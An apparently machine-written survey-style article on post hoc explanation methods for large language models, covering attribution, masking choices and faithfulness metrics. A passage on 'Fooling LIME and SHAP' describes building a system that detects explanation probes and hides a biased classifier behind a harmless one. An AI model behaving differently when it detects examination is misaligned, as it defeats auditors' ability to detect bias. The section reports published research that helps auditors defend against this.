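# Explaining large language models after training with SHAP, LIME, attention rollout, counterfactuals and TCAV: fidelity, scalability and cost

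## What a post hoc explanation of a language model is

A post hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model produced a particular output, made after the model has run and without changing the model. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a paper on how explanations display in right-to-left languages, defines post hoc methods as those that produce a separate explanation after the prediction. A large language model is a neural network that generates text after training on a very large amount of text. An explanation of its output may be a set of scores for the words in the prompt, an edited prompt that would have produced a different answer, or a measurement of how much some concept affected the output.

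People want these explanations for practical and legal reasons. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an engineer who must find out whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, and a safety researcher looking for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful reply. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a legal "right to explanation" to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

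The alternative to post hoc explanation is built-in interpretability, where a model is simple enough, or deliberately structured enough, for a person to follow how it gets from input to output. Linear regression and small decision trees have this property. Large language models, with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ordinarily lack it, although some researchers are trying to build ones that have it. Post hoc methods work on models that already exist, but according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), they rely on approximations of the model's computation instead of the computation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that claims of built-in interpretability also need checking. They point out that researchers had treated attention, a component of nearly all current language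 models, as an explanation in itself before later experiments cast doubt on it.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens long because "Krusty" and "Krab" take two each. The most probable next token is "No", at about 36%. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of this probability, called the log probability, which is −1.02 here. To produce a longer answer, the model appends one token to the text and runs again.

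A language model turns input tokens into logits through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds an update to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other tokens in those proportions. Each layer does this several times in parallel. Huang and Chan (2026) caution in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a large attention weight need not mean a large effect on the output, because the weight sets only the proportion, not how the model uses the information afterwards.

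Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input, including the residual stream. They vary with the input, whereas the parameters are fixed after training. A gradient measures how fast one number, such as a logit, would change if an input value or activation changed slightly.

### Fidelity and plausibility

A local explanation describes why a model produced one output on one input, such as a positive label for a particular review. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many inputs.

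In either case there are two quite different things to want from it. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. (Some authors keep "fidelity" for a narrower quantity, the rate at which a simple imitation of the model reaches the same decisions as the model itself, but many use the two words as synonyms.)

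Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which explanations help users without being faithful to the model. A question-answering system accompanies each answer with a heat map, which colours the input text by supposed importance. The map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with sensible-looking maps, and their performance improves because those answers are right, yet none of the maps has anything to do with how the system reached its answer. Neither user satisfaction nor better decisions by users can therefore establish fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of fidelity tests altogether, arguing that people who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are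 plausible but unfaithful, such as one given to a judge who is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer has the same problem. The reply is more generated text, and Atakishiyev and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the reasoning a model writes out matches the process that produced its output.

A definition that someone can check has to mention experiments. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a set of importance scores:

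- **Agreement:** the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output when someone intervenes on the input, for example by deleting a word.
- **Validity:** the intervention is of a kind that the model met in training.

Without the second condition, a large change in the output may show only that the model performs poorly on damaged text. Even when both conditions are met, fidelity is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will not match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider searching for single counter-examples unproductive. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

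### Five methods and what each is for

A model that labels reviews positive or negative might label the invented review "not bad film" positive. People most often want to know which words mattered for that label, and they usually get an attribution, which is a score for each part of the input. SHAP, LIME and attention rollout all produce attributions.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of the input with words removed at random and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum over the words to those outputs and uses each word's weight as its score.

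SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among the players of a cooperative game, with the words as players and the model's output as the winnings. A word's score is the change in the output when that word is added to the words already present, averaged over all the orders in which the words could be added.

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the position used to predict the model's answer. It requires only one run of the model, with no words removed.

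A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would alter the model's answer. It is an edited input, as close to the original as possible, for which the model gives a different answer. For example, if deleting "not" from "not bad film" turns the label negative, "bad film" is a counterfactual.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) tests whether a concept such as negation mattered for a whole class of outputs, for example all the reviews that the model labels positive. A researcher collects examples of the concept, finds a direction in the model's activations that separates them from other texts, and counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the score of the class.

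Studies of these methods often include Integrated Gradients for comparison. It moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline $x_0$, such as token vectors of all zeros, to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient of the output $f$ along the way, and multiplies it by the distance travelled, so that the $i$-th number in the input receives the score

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

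For a smooth function, these scores add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. This can fail in practice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of the network's parts, Nguyen found a large discrepancy because the routing changed along the line. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) also note in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that there is no agreed way to choose the baseline.

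### Encoders, decoders and the published evidence

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from encoders such as BERT, which few people now have in mind when they speak of a language model. An encoder takes in a whole text at once, and each token can draw on the tokens on both sides of it. Google released BERT in 2018, having trained it largely to fill in masked words. To turn it into a classifier, developers add a small output layer and train the model further on labelled examples. The GPT and Llama models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time, with each token drawing only on itself and the tokens before it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of explanation methods in which LIME and TransSHAP, an adaptation of SHAP to text, appear only with BERT.

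The label "large language model" can hide what kind of model a study explained. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as it classified short English sentences by sentiment. Integrated Gradients performed best, and rollout did poorly because its maps highlighted punctuation and a marker token at the start of the input. But the study judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted tokens plausibly influenced the prediction, which is a test of plausibility. If the model did route information through punctuation, a map showing this would have been rated lower despite being accurate.

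Results from encoders may not carry over to decoders, for several reasons. A classifier has one output to explain, while a generated reply has one for each token, so explaining a six-token answer to the eight-token Krusty Krab question means scoring 48 pairs of input and output tokens. Huang and Chan add that noise can accumulate when a gradient method runs across many generation steps.

Each generated token also becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The preceding French words helped produce "noir" because they called for an adjective, while the meaning came from "black". An attribution that covers the whole context will spread its scores over both. In an experiment with 120 factual questions on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts decoder, the model's own earlier words took 29% of the total attribution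 and the question took 25%. The question's 25% share does not mean that it hardly influenced the answer. This misreading cannot arise with a classifier, which has no earlier output words.

The validity condition is also a problem. BERT saw masked words throughout its pretraining, so a text with some words masked is familiar to it. Decoders learn from ordinary running text, so a prompt with gaps is much further from anything in their training. Attention also differs between the two. In a decoder, every later position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token, which biases any score computed from attention weights regardless of the text's content. The method that ranks first on BERT is therefore worth trying on a decoder, but its rank is weak evidence that it will also be the best method there.

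### What access each method needs

The choice of method often depends on how much access the model's owner gives users. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and read the text that comes back. Some commercial APIs also return log probabilities for the chosen token and a few alternatives. White-box access gives a user the model's parameters, and therefore its attention weights, activations and gradients. Users have this access to open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, which they can download and run themselves.

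| Method | Least access that suffices | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Text outputs | Probabilities register small shifts that leave the answer unchanged |
| SHAP | Text outputs | The same; gradients allow faster versions |
| Counterfactuals | Text outputs | Probabilities show which edits come close to changing the answer |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | Nothing essential |
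| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Nothing essential |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Nothing essential |

Outsiders therefore cannot use attention rollout, TCAV or Integrated Gradients to explain a closed commercial model. The middle level of access, to log probabilities, is now disappearing too. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to drop requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude through software written for OpenAI's interface, lists the log-probability field as always empty, and *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that Claude does not provide log probabilities at all.

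Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models did not return them. The reply was that this was intentional and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

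LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can still run under these conditions, using text alone. The simplest method is to ask for a one-word label and record whether it changes, but this misses shifts too small to change the label. A user can instead estimate the label's probability by repeating each call and counting the answers, though the standard error can still be as high as five percentage points after a hundred repetitions. For longer answers, software can compare texts. The evaluation in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) generates a new answer from the altered prompt and uses a second model to measure whether the new answer still implies the original sentence.

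Chance affects all of these comparisons. The usual way to reduce it is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among probable tokens. OpenAI tells developers to omit that setting whenever reasoning is on, and according to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value below 1. Two calls with the same prompt can then give different answers, so a user who deletes a word and sees the answer change has to rerun both versions before attributing the change to that word.

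A white-box method run on an open-weight model explains only that model. Even if a closed model gives the same answers, the explanation may not apply to it, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

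## Choosing the input units, the way of removing them and the output to explain

LIME, SHAP and other perturbation methods remove parts of an input, run the model again and record how the output changes. The user first has to decide what counts as a part, what, if anything, to replace it with, and which number to record. Different choices can produce different scores, even with the same method and model.

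Units are the parts of the input that receive scores, such as tokens, words, sentences or the fields of a record. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which units to keep. A value function $v$ turns the model's response to a masked input into one number.

### Leave-one-out scores for "not bad film"

Suppose that the units are the three words of the invented review "not bad film", that removing a word means deleting it, and that the value is the model's probability for the label "positive". The invented values are:

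| Words kept | Mask | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 0.50 |
| not | 100 | 0.40 |
| bad | 010 | 0.10 |
| film | 001 | 0.50 |
| not bad | 110 | 0.80 |
| not film | 101 | 0.40 |
| bad film | 011 | 0.10 |
| not bad film | 111 | 0.80 |

The simplest perturbation method, leave-one-out, removes one unit at a time and uses the fall in value as that unit's score. If $N$ is the full set of units, the score of unit $i$ is

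$$A_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Deleting "not" leaves "bad film", so "not" scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. "Bad" scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and "film" scores 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. The method needs only four model calls here, one for the whole phrase and one with each word deleted.

The scores add up to 1.10, but the three words together raise the probability by only 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80. The difference comes from the joint effect of "not" and "bad". On its own, "not" lowers the probability by 0.10 and "bad" lowers it by 0.40. If these effects simply added, the probability for the phrase would be 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0. It is actually 0.80, so the joint effect is 0.80. Deleting either word removes this effect, so both leave-one-out scores include it in full: "not" gets −0.10 + 0.80 = 0.70 and "bad" gets −0.40 + 0.80 = 0.40. Adding the scores therefore counts the joint effect twice.

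Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that leave-one-out scores need not sum to the output, using an example with two units. If the units are worth 0 separately and 1 together, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to 2. The sum can also be too small. In "superb, wonderful film", either adjective may be enough for a positive label, so deleting one changes little and both score close to zero. Each score correctly gives the effect of removing that unit alone, but the scores are not shares of the output.

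### Choosing the units

A model's own tokens are often too small to be useful units, since a score for half of a name means little to a reader. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use grammar software to divide documents into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. They also let the user exclude punctuation and fixed instructions from scoring, and this text then stays in every prompt. In a structured input, the natural unit is a field. Naudot and colleagues, for example, score each symptom in a list describing a patient.

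Using larger units, such as sentences instead of words, reduces the number of model calls needed. There are $2^n$ possible masks for $n$ units, so an article of 20 sentences and 400 words has about a million sentence masks but far too many word masks to evaluate. Removing larger units also disrupts the text less, because an article usually still reads naturally with one sentence missing.

Larger units hide how the parts inside them affect the output. If "not bad" counts as a single unit, its leave-one-out score is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and "film" again scores 0. The scores now add up correctly, but they no longer show that "bad" is a strongly negative word for this model and that "not" reverses it. Similarly, a sentence scored as one unit could get zero if it contains some praise and an equally weighty complaint, even though the model responded strongly to both. Scoring whole documents is enough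 to find which retrieved document an answer came from, but checking whether a model used an applicant's gender requires scoring the particular word or field.

### Removing a unit

A user who takes out a unit has to decide what the model should receive in its place. There are several ways to remove "bad" from the example:

| Way of removing "bad" | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | not film |
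| Placeholder | not UNKNOWN film |
| Neutral replacement | not average film |
| Fluent infilling by another model | not great film |

With white-box access, a user can also leave the text unchanged and either block the model's attention to the word or replace the word's vector with zeros. The average over the data set is a common neutral replacement for a numerical field.

Deleting parts of the input or replacing them with placeholders often produces out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike anything in the training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a variant of LIME that has a language model fill the gaps, gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". The classifier still returns a probability for such a fragment, but its training provides little basis for that probability.

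*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every masked input is then the same, so every score depends on the model's output for a mask token alone. The sentiment data contained no such input, so that output depends largely on the model's starting parameters and training settings, and retraining with a different random seed could change all the scores.

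Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement caused the change in output. They object that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, when these scores partly reflect accidents of training.

Removal can also push a model consistently towards one answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show an image classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts of the scan, with the tumour still visible. A perturbation method would wrongly treat the covered areas as evidence of a tumour. The usual measure of this missingness bias compares how often the model chooses each class on masked and on intact inputs:

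$$D = \sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model puts in class $c$ and $p'_c$ is the share of masked inputs. If a model labelled 50% of intact reviews positive but 90% of masked ones, $D$ would be 0.37. A value of zero means only that the shares match, and errors on individual inputs can still cancel out.

How unusual a masked text is for a model depends on both the model and the method of removing words. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small decoder, one they had fine-tuned for the classification task and one off-the-shelf model trained to follow instructions. They altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in 200 sentences from film reviews, and counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a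 lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three methods of choosing which tokens to alter and, for infilling, three editing models.

| Way of removing tokens | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
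| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Fluent infilling | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Chatbot and API users nearly always deal with an instruction-tuned model, and placeholders, a habit inherited from BERT, performed worst on this kind of model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the fine-tuned model's low figures as a sign of resilience, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unusual text. A model might therefore give broken sentences a normal probability and still classify them erratically.

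Infilling keeps the text fluent but adds new information. "Not great film" is more negative than "not bad film", so the fall in value measures the difference between "bad" and "great" rather than the effect of removing "bad". Averaging over many plausible replacements reduces this problem but multiplies the number of model calls. It is also unclear how much infilling improves the final scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with BERT and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. However, their main test of an explanation deletes the top-ranked text, which may favour scores that also come from deletion.

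Another approach is to train the model on text with parts missing. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text-classification data sets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the company Guide Labs, describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct masked tokens, so a mask in its input is an ordinary sign of missing information. Neither option is available for an existing model that cannot be retrained.

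Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's logits without changing the model. They replace the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the intact input. This reduced missingness bias in several settings, including medical questions put to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they used brain scans to test whether it improved LIME and SHAP explanations. The method requires access to logits, and the resulting scores describe the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use. Someone who can see only the model's text output can at least remove units in two different ways and distrust any score that changes a lot between them.

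### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

If masked inputs look different from real ones, a dishonest developer can build a model that treats them differently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this with three tabular data sets: COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending, Communities and Crime, and German Credit. They began with a biased classifier $f$ that relied on race or, for the credit data, on gender. They then trained a detector to separate real records from the altered records that LIME and SHAP generate, and combined the two with a harmless classifier $\psi$:

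$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector judges } x \text{ to be real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On real records, the combined system $e$ made almost exactly the same decisions as the biased classifier $f$. LIME and SHAP mostly tested $e$ on altered records, so they mostly measured the harmless classifier. They correctly ranked race or gender as the most important feature of $f$, but for $e$ they gave much of that importance to unrelated features.

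Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* and got nearly identical results. They rated the detector by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed and false detections. LIME withstood the attack until the F1 score reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, whereas SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 and deteriorated gradually.

Both experiments used small classifiers and tables, so they do not establish how well the attack would work on a language model. The results from Gemma-2b suggest that detecting masked inputs, at least, would be easy, because more than nine in ten sentences with mask tokens were abnormal according to the instruction-tuned model's probabilities. Replacing the masked words with fluent text would make the altered inputs harder to detect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend that someone other than the developer choose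 the masked inputs and compute the explanation, and that they be allowed many model calls.

### Choosing the output to explain

For a single label, the output to explain can be a logit, a probability or a log probability, and the choice affects the scores. With log probabilities, "not" scores $\ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08$ and "bad" scores $\ln(0.80/0.40) = 0.69$. This makes "not" three times as important as "bad", compared with 1.75 times with plain probabilities. A single logit can mislead because removing a word may raise the logits of all the labels equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid this by subtracting each token's score for the runner-up label from its score for the chosen label, so the difference explains why the model chose one label over the other.

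For a longer answer, a user with access to the model's probabilities can attach the original answer $y$ to the masked input $x$ and measure how probable the model still finds it. The usual value is the average log probability over the answer's $\ell$ tokens:

$$v = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

Averaging over the answer's tokens can hide an important change in one of them. If the answer is "She was born in Houston" and masking removes Houston from the input, the probability of "Houston" may fall sharply while "was" remains just as likely after "She".

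When only the model's text output is available, the user generates a new answer from the masked input and measures its similarity to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where Beyoncé was born, which the model originally answers with "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the relevant passage, it replies "Not in the context", and the similarity is 0.01. When "and raised" and a later clause about her rise to fame are removed from the input, it replies "She was born in Houston". The similarity is then 0.4, less than half that of an unchanged answer, even though the birthplace is the same.

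These measures can lead to quite different explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings of text units for a small summarisation model, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Rankings from five text-similarity measures had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log probabilities. They recommend log probabilities where available, because those rankings held up best when evaluated with other measures. The best substitute was BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's vectors for their words. Of the 88 machine-learning practitioners they surveyed, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations more faithful and 35% chose the log-probability ones. These responses are evidence only of how plausible the explanations seem.

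### Sampled answers and reasoning models

When a model samples its output, the user can run each masked input several times and average the values, or store one answer for each mask and reuse it whenever that mask comes up. Reusing answers saves calls and keeps the calculation consistent, whereas fresh draws can stop Shapley scores from adding up to the total change. However, Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers makes the model look less random than it is. An unusual first answer will also distort every score that depends on it.

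Averaging takes many runs because a leave-one-out score is the difference between two estimates. If the model chooses a label about half the time, 100 runs with the word and 100 without it give a standard error of about seven percentage points. Reducing the standard error to two points takes about 1,250 runs of each version. Far fewer runs would be enough to detect the large effect of "not", but not an effect of a few points.

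Reasoning models, which write out a long working text before they answer, add a further source of variation. The probability of an answer $y$ now depends on every reasoning text $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r).$$

There are far too many possible reasoning texts to sum over. A user with white-box access could keep the original reasoning and mask only the prompt, but reasoning often repeats the prompt. If the reasoning notes that "not bad" is mild praise, deleting "not" from a review in the prompt may barely affect the answer, and the word will look unimportant. Generating new reasoning for each masked input lets the deletion have its full effect. The new reasoning can differ from run to run and lead to different answers, so the user has to generate it several times for each masked input and count how often each answer appears.

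Each of those runs takes a lot of compute, which Naudot and colleagues name as an obstacle to attribution for reasoning models. They suggest treating the reasoning steps as units and scoring each step's contribution to the answer. These scores could identify the step that determined the answer, but finding the words in the prompt that led to that step would require a separate attribution.

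## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An attribution implies testable predictions. If "not" has the highest score in "not bad film", removing it should change the output more than removing "film" does. But whoever runs the test has to choose which units to remove, how to remove them, how many to remove and which output to measure. People who make these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that favors the method they prefer.

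Huang and Chan tested versions of their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, that drew on 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the model's layers, and kept the best version for each model and data set. They chose it using the same measures on which they then compared Grad-ELLM with other methods, most of which ran with default settings. It is safer to decide how the whole test will work before running any explanation method.

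### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual definitions of the two most common measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven English data sets. Let $R$ be the set of units with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency loss} = v(N) - v(R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in value when the top units go, so it should be high. The sufficiency loss is the fall when only the top units stay, so it should be low. (Some papers report one minus the loss, which makes high values good for both.) With one top word, "not bad film" gives:

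| Word ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| bad | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| film | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |

An explanation that ranks "not" first scores better on both measures than one that ranks "bad" first. But "film" has the lowest sufficiency loss of any single word, even though it has no effect on this model in any combination. On its own, "film" leaves the model undecided at 0.50, while either "not" or "bad" alone pushes it towards "negative". A very short extract can therefore score badly on sufficiency because its words mean something different out of context. Keeping both "not" and "bad" reduces the loss to zero.

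A low comprehensiveness score is also ambiguous when a language model can answer without the input. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, or may refuse to answer the damaged prompt. In tests on Wikipedia biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports limited comprehensiveness for all the methods compared, because models can write plausible text from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that attributes the answer to the removed words. Running the model with the whole passage removed helps to separate the two cases. If the answer still hardly changes, no attribution to the passage could have scored well.

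This is why many papers divide comprehensiveness by $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the fall in output when the whole text is removed. In the example that fall is 0.30, so "not" scores 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Values above 1 are possible because removing some words can change the output more than removing all of them, as deleting "not" to leave "bad film" does here.

### Deletion curves and the surrogate's R²

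A deletion curve avoids having to pick one number of units. The tester removes the top unit, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left, and records the value each time. If $R_k$ is the set of the top $k$ units out of $n$, the area under the curve is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(N \setminus R_k).$$

Removing units in the order of a faithful ranking should make the value fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Removing "not", "bad" and "film" in that order gives values of 0.80, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50, an area of 0.475. Swapping "not" and "bad" raises the area to 0.55. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the top-ranked units first, so a larger area is better.

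Testing every value of $k$ on long texts would take too many model calls, so *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows DeYoung and colleagues in averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Using larger units also saves calls. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested explanations of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B by replacing whole prompt sentences, one after another, with end-of-sequence tokens.

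All these measures use only the order of the scores. To test their sizes, one can treat the scores as a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the language model on masked versions of the input. For a mask $z$, the surrogate adds up the scores of the units that remain, plus a constant:

$$g(z) = A_0 + \sum_i A_i z_i .$$

The tester then draws a set $M$ of masks that played no part in producing the scores and compares predictions with results:

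$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{z \in M} (v(z) - g(z))^2}{\sum_{z \in M} (v(z) - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average value over those masks. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. This is close to the agreement condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, except that $R^2$ is an average and can hide a few large errors. It also depends on the masks: scores that predict the effect of removing one word may fail when half the text is missing.

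The leave-one-out scores for "not bad film" do that. They are 0.70, 0.40 and 0, and the constant is −0.30, which makes the prediction for the full phrase correct. Computing them used four of the eight masks. On the other four, the predictions for "not" alone and "bad" alone are exact, but those for "film" alone and for the empty text are −0.30, an impossible probability, when the real value is 0.50. The $R^2$ on these four masks is −10.9. The scores order the words sensibly, but their sizes don't predict what happens when both "not" and "bad" are removed. Even the best weighted sum, fitted to all eight masks, would reach an $R^2$ of only 0.36, because no sum can represent the joint effect of the two words.

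### Soft perturbation and its bias towards high scores

Removing the top three words treats them alike even if one has a score of 0.9 and another 0.2, and it leaves unnatural text. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed removing only part of each token by randomly setting some of the numbers in its vector to zero, in a proportion that depends on its score. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers in Soft-NS, the sufficiency version, and loses about 90% in Soft-NC, the comprehensiveness version.

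Zhao and Aletras then checked how often each measure rated a real attribution better than random scores for the same text. Across four data sets and three encoders, Soft-NC did so in 53% of cases, compared with 39% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft-NS did so in 46%, compared with 35% for ordinary sufficiency. Chance would give about 50%. The soft versions did better, but either the measures are poor at telling real attributions from random ones, or many of the real attributions were no better than random.

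Huang and Chan studied a version for decoders. It keeps each token's whole vector with a probability equal to the token's score $s_i$, and otherwise sets it to zero. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the resulting change in the next-token probabilities, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ the change when the scores are instead the probabilities of removal, and $\Delta_0$ the change when every vector is zero. Then

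$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

High values are good for both. The changes are Hellinger distances, which run from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

The flaw Huang and Chan found is that larger scores raise both Soft-NS and Soft-NC, even when each token's share of the total score stays the same. In Soft-NS, the expected number of tokens kept equals the sum of the scores, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 1.8 tokens on average, while scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep 0.6. Keeping more tokens leaves the output closer to the original, which raises Soft-NS. In Soft-NC, larger scores remove more tokens, which raises that measure.

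On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 62 for Grad-ELLM and 18 to 21 for four gradient methods. Random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than all six established methods in the comparison, which ranged from 0.032 to 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM scored higher, at 0.138.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a fixed target $\pi$:

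$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens, but the spread of the scores can still differ. For a target of 0.6, the scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.69, 0.61 and 0.50, which keep 1.8 tokens, as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 do. The adjusted scores are much closer together, so multiplying all of a method's scores by a constant can still change its result.

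Huang and Chan ran the corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, with targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and 15 random perturbations at each, and took the area under the curve. They used two sentiment data sets, one of yes/no questions and two of open-ended generation. Besides raw attention and Integrated Gradients, the methods included three other gradient-based ones (Saliency, Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT), Value Zeroing, which blanks a token's vectors and measures the effect, and ReAGent, which swaps tokens for substitutes from another model. The averages were:

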